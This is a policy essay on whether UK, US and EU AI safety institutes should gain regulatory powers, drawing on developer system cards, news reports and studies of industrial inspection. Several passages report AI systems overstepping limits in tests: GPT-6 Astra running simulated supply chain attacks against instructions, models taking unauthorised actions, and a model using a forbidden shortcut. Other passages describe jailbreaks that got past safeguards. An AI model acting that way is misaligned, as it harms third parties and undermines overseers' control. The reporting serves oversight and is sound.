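Early access to a model protects the public only if someone acts on what the testers find. Supporters of advisory institutes believe developers usually act on findings, and the published record partly supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many flaws that British and American testers reported, in one case within a day. But as of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because an institute advised it to.

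### What happened to the flaws in GPT-5

One of the strongest claims about the UK institute's influence concerns GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to a 2026 article from CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. The article gives no source for this.

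OpenAI's documents don't support the claim. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the institute found several ways past the model's built-in refusals. A separate filter flagged the dangerous answers from all but one of these methods. That method got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched", so at least one known flaw was apparently still open when the model was released.

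OpenAI argued that this flaw posed little danger, because anyone trying to develop the method would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That may be right, since the institute's testers had inside knowledge of the filters and didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. But OpenAI was judging the risk of its own product a few hours or days before a major launch.

CEPA's figure probably comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post published a month later. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" (sorted by urgency) more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK institute (AISI). The reports covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer. Some led to product changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules or to further training of its filters. OpenAI did not claim that every flaw would have helped someone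 make a weapon, or that it had fixed every flaw before release.

From May to August 2025, the institute's staff met OpenAI's engineers about once a week. The staff attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and the staff attacked it again. OpenAI also built special versions of its system for them to test. OpenAI reported that, in the institute's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months.

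It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into other tests of its biological safeguards, and several private groups tested GPT-5 by attacking it before its release. One of them, FAR.AI, found weaknesses that OpenAI planned to fix partly after the launch. OpenAI seems to have treated government and private testers much the same. It took their findings seriously and fixed what it could, but there is no sign that it moved the launch date for either.

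### Quick repairs and slower ones

The fastest documented response followed a report from the US centre. In July 2025 the centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The centre had early access to the product but found the flaws in the version already on sale, so the fix could only shorten customers' exposure.

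Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes five weaknesses that the two bodies found in the filters protecting its models. Anthropic had patched the first. The second led it to redesign its safeguards against a whole class of attacks, which is much more work than blocking a single attack. It had improved its filters in response to two others and was still working on the last. Government testers found problems both before and after Anthropic released the models. The company gave no dates for its repairs, so readers can't tell how long each flaw stayed open.

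Most of this evidence comes from the companies that made the repairs, and a company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it left alone. The UK institute's announcement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, directed readers to the two companies' posts and did not list what the institute had reported or what remained unfixed. NIST also cited the posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements".

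These repairs were also in the companies' interest. OpenAI would want to fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers, no matter who found it. A patch takes some engineers' time, and the company can present it as proof that it takes safety seriously. A developer's willingness to make such repairs is weak evidence of what it would do if the only adequate response were to postpone a launch while rivals were trying to release first.

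The repairs also haven't made any model secure, since the UK institute's staff could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. But this was getting harder, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For one kind of malicious request, getting round a model's safeguards took about 40 times as much effort as it had for a model released six months earlier. This applied only to the best-protected models and some kinds of request, and safeguards still varied a lot in quality between models. Companies that act on findings can make an attack slow and expensive, which will put off many criminals but perhaps not a well-funded group.

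### What the 2026 system cards show

By 2026 developers regularly mentioned the UK institute's work in their system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a separate section on the institute's tests of the model's protections against hacking. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute but none discovered by the US centre.

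It is good that companies publish these findings, but they can publish a flaw without fixing it. A flaw described in a system card is one the developer knew about when it released the model. In June, for example, a peer complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 despite the institute's findings. Even when a company does fix a flaw, nobody outside it may have checked the fix. According to Charlie Maynard, the institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

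GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September 2026, is a harder case because the institute's results conflicted with the company's. Before the public release, the institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its task. It ran the test in a simulation, with Astra's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

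The institute then rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The institute cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute thought Astra might attempt such attacks in the real world too.

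OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut they were forbidden to use. Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and break them in another. OpenAI acknowledged that its experiment did not prove Astra would respect limits elsewhere. But the two sets of tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, and OpenAI was free to rely on its own.

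The institute published its findings in late September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI does not seem to have hidden them in the meantime. Socket, a security company, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card already described outside tests with very similar results, although OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement. OpenAI therefore probably knew the main findings when it released Astra.

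OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers use it with tools. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to its experience of running Astra internally. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that its own investigation had placed Astra at the "critical" level for hacking, which led it to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI had defined that level and chosen the safeguards itself. The institute's findings may have contributed to these decisions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

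A developer can also dispute a finding. An OpenAI model took two of the 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's July tests, and a company spokesperson replied that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). OpenAI also thought the two sides had understood the rules of the test differently, because the institute had given the agents live internet access while meaning to authorise attacks only on its simulated networks. This is a reasonable objection, and the institute had acknowledged that its conditions were unusual. But in an advisory system nobody else has the job of judging such an objection, so the developer decides for itself whether it is good enough.

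The UK institute published another serious finding on 1 December. It had spent five months building a simulated company network and did not expect any model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

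OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew the result when it released the model. The National Cyber Security Centre used the finding to urge British organisations to reassess their defences, but anyone able to get round the public safeguards had already had the model for two weeks. Officials may have warned some organisations privately before this public warning.

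### No release is known to have waited for an institute

The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. At almost the same time, the UK institute published findings about a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico connected the two events in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, but offered no evidence that the institute had influenced OpenAI's decision. The institute's published tests were also of a different model.

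As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic also decided on its own to keep Mythos from the public in April. In June the US centre appears to have tested the Anthropic models shortly before the government forced their withdrawal, but Transformer concluded that the centre's results had little influence on what happened.

None of this proves that developers would ignore an institute that asked them to wait. The UK institute keeps much of its research private, according to The New York Times, and a company has little reason to announce that officials talked it out of a launch. The institute may also never have asked a developer to wait, in which case none has refused. Its public reports describe what models can do but don't recommend whether to release them. The record shows that two companies often repair flaws when asked, but not whether they would postpone a launch if the institute told them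 to in writing.

OpenAI or Anthropic made all the repairs described here, and these two companies have worked with the institutes for longer than most of their competitors and published the most about that work. A company that is reluctant to share its models might also be slower to fix them.

### Factory inspections with and without fines

Researchers have better data on whether factories respond to inspectors, because governments have carried out many inspections and recorded the injuries that followed. In the United States, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can fine employers for breaking safety rules. Haviland and colleagues (2012), in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates, 1998–2005*, studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania. They found that injuries fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year in the two years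 after an inspection that led to a fine, but found no such effect after inspections without a fine.

This finding is weaker evidence against advisory institutes, which can inspect but never fine, than it first appears. Inspectors don't hand out fines at random, and a factory that escaped one often had fewer violations and so less room to improve. Its managers also knew that the inspector could have fined it, so even an inspection without a penalty was not purely advisory. The effect also appeared only at workplaces with between 20 and 250 employees, and the leading AI developers are much larger.

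*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) similarly found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Combining many studies makes it less likely that the Pennsylvania result was a fluke, but does not remove the problem that fined and unfined workplaces differed before inspection.

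California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fairer comparison. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell 9.4% at the workplaces the agency inspected, compared with similar workplaces that it could have inspected but did not. This is good evidence that inspections by an agency with legal powers work, but the study did not compare that agency with one that could only advise.

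OSHA also funds a free service for smaller businesses that is closer to what some people want for AI. A consultant visits the workplace, keeps the results confidential, and cannot fine anyone. In return, the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard by a deadline. If it doesn't, the consultant's office has to notify OSHA's inspectors. The employer can speak fairly openly during the visit, but it isn't free to ignore a serious finding. A government could give an AI safety institute a similar role if there were a regulator to notify when a developer failed to fix a serious problem.

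AI developers probably have stronger reasons than factory owners to act on advice they could ignore. Newspapers around the world report the UK institute's findings, and a developer with a bad reputation may lose customers or prompt a new law. Few Pennsylvania factories faced that kind of attention. But attention puts the most pressure on developers when the institute publishes its findings, and it often does so after the developer has released the model.

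### A chemical industry promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A few years later the main trade association of the American chemical industry introduced Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common codes on safety and pollution. At first the association did not use outside inspectors to check that members complied, and it had no effective way to punish those that didn't.

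King and Lenox (2000) tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used companies' official reports of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, and allowed for differences in size and type of production. Members improved more slowly than companies that had never joined. King and Lenox thought some members were benefiting from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others, and concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

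These results are more of a warning about AI companies' voluntary commitments, such as those several of them published with the White House in September 2026, than about the institutes. Responsible Care asked companies to improve in general, whereas an institute tells a company's engineers about a specific flaw and often demonstrates it. The engineers can't easily convince themselves they have already fixed it, and the institute can retest the model. The programme's record is most relevant to findings with no simple fix, such as a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, because a company can promise to work on the problem and no one can tell whether it has done enough.

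### How much candour would powers have to cost?

A simple calculation can show how access, candour and compliance trade off against each other. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that:

Dangers averted = share of models tested × share of dangers found × share acted on

An advisory institute tests only 90% of new models because a few developers refuse to share theirs. Developers' engineers speak frankly to its staff, so it finds 60% of the dangers in the models it tests, and developers act on 70% of what it finds. It therefore averts about 38% of all dangers (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7).

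An institute with regulatory powers tests every model and can make developers act on 98% of its findings. But engineers are now more guarded, so it finds only 40% of the dangers and averts 39% (1.0 × 0.4 × 0.98). The powers have made almost no difference, because the loss of candour offsets nearly all the gains in access and compliance.

The two institutes do equally well when the one with powers finds about 38.6% of the dangers, since 1.0 × 0.386 × 0.98 is also about 0.38. That is about 36% fewer dangers than the advisory institute finds, at 60%. On these assumptions, powers are worth having if they would reduce the share of dangers the institute finds by less than 36%, and otherwise it should stay advisory.

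The answer changes a lot for the developers least willing to listen. If they act on only 30% of findings, the advisory institute averts about 16% of dangers (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3). The institute with powers would then do worse only if it lost more than about 72% of what it could otherwise find. The table also includes a mixed industry, in which a fifth of the dangers come from these developers and the rest from developers that act on 70% of findings.

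| Developers | Dangers averted by an advisory institute | Loss of candour that would cancel the benefit of powers |
|---|---|---|
| All act on 70% of findings | 38% | 36% |
| Mixed industry | 33% | 43% |
| All act on 30% of findings | 16% | 72% |

The case for powers may be stronger for unwilling developers than the table suggests. A company that ignores most findings probably wasn't volunteering much information, so powers would put less candour at risk. With a cooperative developer, they would put more at risk and bring less benefit.

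The result also depends on the assumption that an institute with powers secures action on 98% of its findings. An AI regulator could be as hesitant as the American nuclear regulator was over the Davis-Besse plant. If it secured action on only 90% of its findings, it would avert 36% of dangers in the first example, slightly fewer than the advisory institute would.

The formula leaves out the harm that an institute's powers can do, such as blocking a safe model that may have been useful to hospitals or software companies. It also gives all dangers the same weight, although one flaw that helped somebody make a biological weapon could matter more than a thousand minor ones. A repair made a month after release counts the same as one made before release.

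The formula omits some effects that favour an advisory institute, such as the benefit of warning hospitals about a finding the developer ignored. It also omits dangers that a developer may remove before the institute sees the model because it expects an inspection with consequences, which favours giving the institute powers. Multiplying the three shares is also accurate only if the models the institute never sees are about as dangerous as the ones it tests. If developers hold back the models they are most worried about, an advisory institute that tests 90% of models will miss considerably more than 10% of the danger.

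## Do technical skill and international ties depend on having no powers?

Supporters of the advisory model also think it helps the UK institute attract good researchers and work with foreign governments. A scientist may prefer designing tests to writing enforcement notices, and foreign officials may share results more readily with a laboratory than with a regulator. Both ideas are plausible, but the US centre also has no powers and is much smaller and poorer than the UK institute. The EU AI Office does have powers, yet it belongs to the same international network as the other two.

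### Budgets, staff and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in September 2026. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million. It has more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, according to its own progress report. Research Professional News reported that a committee of MPs was already praising its "impressive and growing" team that month.

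In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), did not include a timetable for spending it. The money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

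Sources disagree about the US centre's funding, mainly because some leave out a loan. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, and Transformer reports that the loan is split across two years. Adding half the loan to the money from Congress gives about $15 million for 2026. The Associated Press gave the $10 million figure in November and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer used $15 million and found that the UK institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which is roughly what £66 million is worth.

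Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, so the US centre probably employs a few dozen people. The UK institute therefore spends up to twice as much per employee, though that spending covers things like computing as well as salaries.

Neither body can match what developers pay. Many of the UK institute's staff took a pay cut to join. In 2025 its job adverts offered the most senior researchers about £145,000 a year, more than half of it as a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. In the United States, most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times what a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science earns.

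The EU AI Office is harder to compare, because it has many jobs besides testing. In May 2024 the European Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing the risks of AI models.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66m a year, plus £120m promised in October 2026 | $10m a year, or about $15m in 2026 with the loan | Funded through the Commission |
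| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (September 2026) | Less than a third of the UK institute's total (July 2026) | More than 140 of all kinds planned (May 2024) |
| Pay | Up to about £145,000 for senior researchers (2025) | Federal limits, mostly about $200,000 | EU pay scales |
| Main published work | Test results, testing software and a report on trends (2024–2026) | Model assessments, which the administration stopped it publishing in June 2026 | Code of practice for developers (July 2025) |

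### Why the UK institute has more expertise

Powers can't explain the gap between the British and American bodies, since neither has any. The UK institute grew from about 30 researchers to more than 100 with no change in its powers. It also got much more money during that time, which is a more likely explanation for its size.

Size matters because a larger institute can cover more dangers at once. The UK institute tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and still has staff to build tools for other testers, such as Inspect, the testing software it released for free in 2024. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered two years of tests. AI models were completing about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The length of hacking tasks that models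 could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, a trend that an institute can measure only by repeating tests over years.

But money isn't the whole explanation. The US centre has hired some of the strongest technical people in Washington despite its small budget, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also credits the centre with consistently rigorous evaluations. A poorly funded institute can evidently attract a few excellent people, though it may struggle to hire enough of them.

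The US centre and the London institute also differ in political support. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the US centre. Two months later the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Scientists who want to publish their work might now hesitate to go there, however much it paid. In London, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI.

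The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that a much stronger American centre would need 80 to 150 technical staff, $67 million to $155 million a year, and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would also need permission to hire quickly and pay more than usual, and a computing facility secure enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a developer's model. The memo leaves new legal powers for officials to study later. In this plan, the centre's skill depends on its budget and hiring rules, so it could have the same scientists and computers with or without a veto over model releases.

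Powers could also bring in money. The draft Great American AI Act would give the centre $100 million a year and have it license the private auditors that inspect developers, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would mostly let the centre continue its present work and would raise the centre's funding only to $20 million. That sum reflects a House spending ceiling, so the difference doesn't show that Congress will pay for powers but not for advice. Still, legislators may find it harder to leave a body short of staff if they have given it legal duties.

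### Would enforcement drive researchers away?

An institute with powers would have to keep records that could stand up in court, answer companies' lawyers and meet legal deadlines. Researchers who dislike this work might leave, and those who stay might have less time for research. The government could hire lawyers to do some of the work, but researchers would still have to explain to judges why their tests were sound.

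According to the Bloomberg column, the institute's staff talk privately about their worries over new AI systems, and many want the government to intervene more. But they may not want to work for a regulator themselves.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, is a useful precedent because its scientists could often do similar work at research agencies. In *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), Congress's audit office found that most types of scientist were leaving the FDA at higher rates than their counterparts at other public health agencies. This fits the worry about researchers leaving. However, drug companies had been paying fees since the 1990s in return for faster reviews, and the auditors linked the turnover to the heavier workload. Drug companies also had a clear reason to hire people who knew how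 the FDA judged applications. The comparison can't show how many scientists left because they disliked enforcement itself.

Work on rules can also crowd out research. The AI Act gave the EU AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code of practice ready for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with the office's help, and it was published that July. Around the same time, the UK institute was publishing test results and tools. The difference could reflect the office's youth as much as its legal duties, but a small team will usually put a legal deadline ahead of research.

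Some regulators protect research from this pressure. When Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, it required a separate research office, so that the commission's scientists would not spend all their time on licences. At the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, some scientists divide their time between laboratory research and reviewing companies' applications. A reviewer who still works in a laboratory may be harder to mislead about a new technique.

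CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recommends the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model for AI safety institutes. The agency crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Manufacturers use good ratings in their advertising, so they have a reason to make safer cars without being ordered to. The agency also writes binding safety standards and can order recalls, and these powers have not stopped it from running a respected testing programme. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because crash testing is a more settled science than AI testing, and the agency can buy a finished car without asking the manufacturer for anything secret.

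None of these regulators competes for staff with employers quite like today's AI developers. An AI institute that took on enforcement would probably lose some researchers and some research time. But the government could reduce the loss by hiring enforcement staff and protecting researchers' time for research. It would also lose people to higher salaries even if the institute stayed advisory.

### Testers who used to work for the developers

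The UK institute gets much of its skill by hiring from the companies it tests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A former employee knows which internal tests matter and where a safeguard is likely to be weak. She may also have friends at her old company or hope to return, and she might give the company the benefit of the doubt without meaning to.

Hashim compares experts joining AI companies to staff moving between regulators and the industries they police. Companies offer money and a close view of the technology that outsiders can't get. Dean Ball, who opposes a licensing system, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. The move doesn't weaken his earlier argument, but it shows how quickly companies can recruit people who might otherwise check their claims.

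Making the institute a regulator would not solve this problem, since regulators lose people to industry too. It would increase the stakes, because a tester hoping for a job at Anthropic could then influence whether Anthropic made millions from a launch. The institute could adopt the waiting period that Anthropic proposed for outside evaluators, but that might deter recruits who planned to work in the public sector only briefly between better-paid jobs.

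The institute's staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Both an advisory institute and a regulator need some secrecy, because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker or a competitor. But a regulator normally has to give reasons when it refuses a licence or lifts a restriction, and a court can examine those reasons. If an advisory institute finds a problem and the developer releases the model anyway, the public may never learn that they disagreed.

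Some of the institute's ties to developers go beyond testing. In December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, had £27 million by February 2026, and counts Anthropic among its partners. The institute benefits from these arrangements because the companies have researchers and equipment it lacks, but they also give it more to lose in a dispute with them.

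The British government is starting to depend on AI developers for work outside the institute too. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits may well help detect an epidemic, and they cost the companies less than their face value. But ministers deciding whether to regulate the two companies will know that one of their flagship projects relies on them.

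Some evidence suggests that this closeness has not silenced the institute. It published Anthropic's 17 unauthorised actions in its July tests and the simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither company is likely to have welcomed the publicity. These publications don't show whether the institute softened or withheld other findings, and its staff couldn't tell anyone if it had.

Industry's praise for the institute is similarly ambiguous. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that the institute would be "a good candidate" to evaluate developers' work. The trade body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it asked the government to increase the institute's funding. Companies may respect the institute's work, but they may also prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator.

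The US centre has a different problem with independence, because it stopped publishing its assessments in June under pressure from its own government. Regulatory powers might not have helped, since the same administration could have told officials how to use them. A law requiring the centre to publish its findings would have been more useful.

### An international network with a regulator in it

In May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement, which led to an international network of AI safety institutes. They agreed that their institutes should complement each other and develop a common understanding of AI safety, but CSIS notes that they set no specific goals and created no mechanism for working together. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members of the network, and Kenya joined instead.

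The members met for the first time in San Francisco that November. Before the meeting, experts from Britain, the United States and Singapore had led a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages. The most useful finding was that even small differences in how they set up the tests and ran the model could change its score. If two governments can get different scores from the same model, they will struggle to agree on whether it is dangerous.

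In a second exercise, led by Singapore, the network tested two freely available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The testers also used an AI system to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grades. An English-speaking institute could easily have missed both problems.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes looked at whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and at how to test the agents' hacking ability. They mainly wanted to improve their methods and did not present the results as a ranking of models. An agent takes many steps and can fail safely by accident or succeed by an unsafe route, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as check the outcome.

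By February 2026 the network had a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

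The EU AI Office has been a member of the network from the start, which is strong evidence that institutes with regulatory powers can cooperate on measurement. For most of this time the office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the other members knew it would gain that power in August 2026. CSIS saw the office's future role as a reason for the United States to take part. The office was about to help set rules for developers that were nearly all American, and the network gave American officials a chance to influence the technical ideas behind those rules.

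When the Trump administration renamed the US centre in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against what it saw as regulatory overreach by other governments, according to the Investing News Network. The centre still remained in the network with the EU. American and European testers can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if their governments disagree about what to do with the result.

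The EU's membership is weaker evidence that institutes would share secret information with a regulator. The first two joint tests used models that anybody could download, so nobody had to trust the EU AI Office with a developer's unreleased product. Institutes often can't share that kind of material even with other advisory bodies. They might welcome a regulator at a workshop on methods but still keep their most sensitive results from it.

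*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives three reasons why institutes are well placed to help write international standards: they employ experts, they already work across borders, and they can bring together people from their own country's AI sector. They also have the credibility of a government body. A regulator could have all these qualities. Standards are usually voluntary, but they become binding if a government refers to them in a law, so an institute's technical work could end up in regulation even if the institute enforces nothing itself.

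Regulators may also need personal contacts abroad in an emergency. AI Safety Asia (2026) argues that joint testing builds the trust that lets regulators call each other and compare evidence before a crisis spreads. The group promotes cooperation on AI governance and wants more joint work, and the network has yet to show such benefits in a major crisis. But if the argument is right, testers would be more useful to each other when some of them had the power to act on what they heard.

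### Agreements between individual governments

The closest partnership has been between Britain and the United States. Under their April 2024 agreement, the two institutes planned to share research, staff and access to models, and later that year they tested two unreleased models together. The US institute and the EU AI Office had a more limited arrangement, a dialogue about developing evaluation tools that they opened in spring 2024.

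This pattern fits the claim that advisory bodies share more with each other, but it also fits the much longer history of British and American intelligence sharing. Britain's other early partnerships help show which explanation is better. In February 2024 the UK institute agreed to do safety research with Inria, a French public research body, and in May it announced a partnership with Canada's institute. Neither partner was a regulator, but the partnerships didn't lead to joint tests of unreleased models like those with the Americans. Having no powers was evidently not enough to produce the closest cooperation, and it did not protect the British–American partnership from the 17-day hold on UK access in 2026.

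Britain's agreement with Australia is equally hard to interpret. Both countries rely on voluntary testing, but they have also shared intelligence for decades. Japan and South Korea are a better test because they lack such a close alliance, and their institutes' lack of powers did not quickly produce a close partnership. Both institutes are advisory and joined the network at the beginning, but they held their first joint technical workshop only in October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that about 30 people attended over two days.

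In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She told Reuters the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham went further on 30 November by opening the institute's expertise to other countries. He hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

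France and Germany are in the EU, so they already have a regulator for general-purpose models. Britain offered to work with them anyway, though they could presumably use what they learn to help the EU enforce its law. If Britain replaced its institute with a regulator or set one up alongside it, France and Germany would have little reason to turn the offer down. American cooperation is less certain. An administration that dislikes foreign regulation might share less with an institute that could hold back an American model, and Britain can't easily replace what it gets from the United States.

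### How governments could find out

The EU AI Office and the UK institute could each publish how much of their time technical staff spend on research, how many leave each year, and where they go. If European researchers left more often after enforcement began in August 2026, and blamed the enforcement work, the worry that powers drive away skilled staff would look justified. It would not look justified if both bodies lost people mainly to developers that paid more. Congress could provide a second test by raising the US centre's budget to the British level without giving it powers. If the centre then found as many flaws as the UK institute does, money would be the best explanation for the present gap between them.

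Parliament could check the institute's independence by asking the National Audit Office, which already examines confidential government work, to compare a sample of the institute's private findings with what the institute published. The auditors could look for cases where a developer asked for a change and got it. They could also check whether testers judged their former employers more gently than other companies.

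To test whether powers weaken international ties, members of the network could record what they share with the EU AI Office now that it has its powers. If they stopped sending it unpublished methods that they still sent to Canada or Japan, powers would seem to weaken ties. The most informative case would be an institute that gained powers while its alliances stayed the same. For example, if Parliament gave the UK institute the right to demand models, officials could count the unreleased test results the US centre shared with it in the year before and the year after.

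## What the turn from safety to security did to the institutes' influence

An institute without powers also depends on politicians wanting its advice, and their priorities change. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names and gave national security more weight in their work. Neither institute gained or lost legal powers. By late November 2026 the UK institute's directors were writing directly to the Prime Minister, while the US centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

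### Britain's change in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse. It would also assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

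Kyle said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with those subjects. He explained that AI systems had steadily improved over the previous 18 months in the abilities that matter most for national security, and that the new name fitted what the public expected of such a body. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download.

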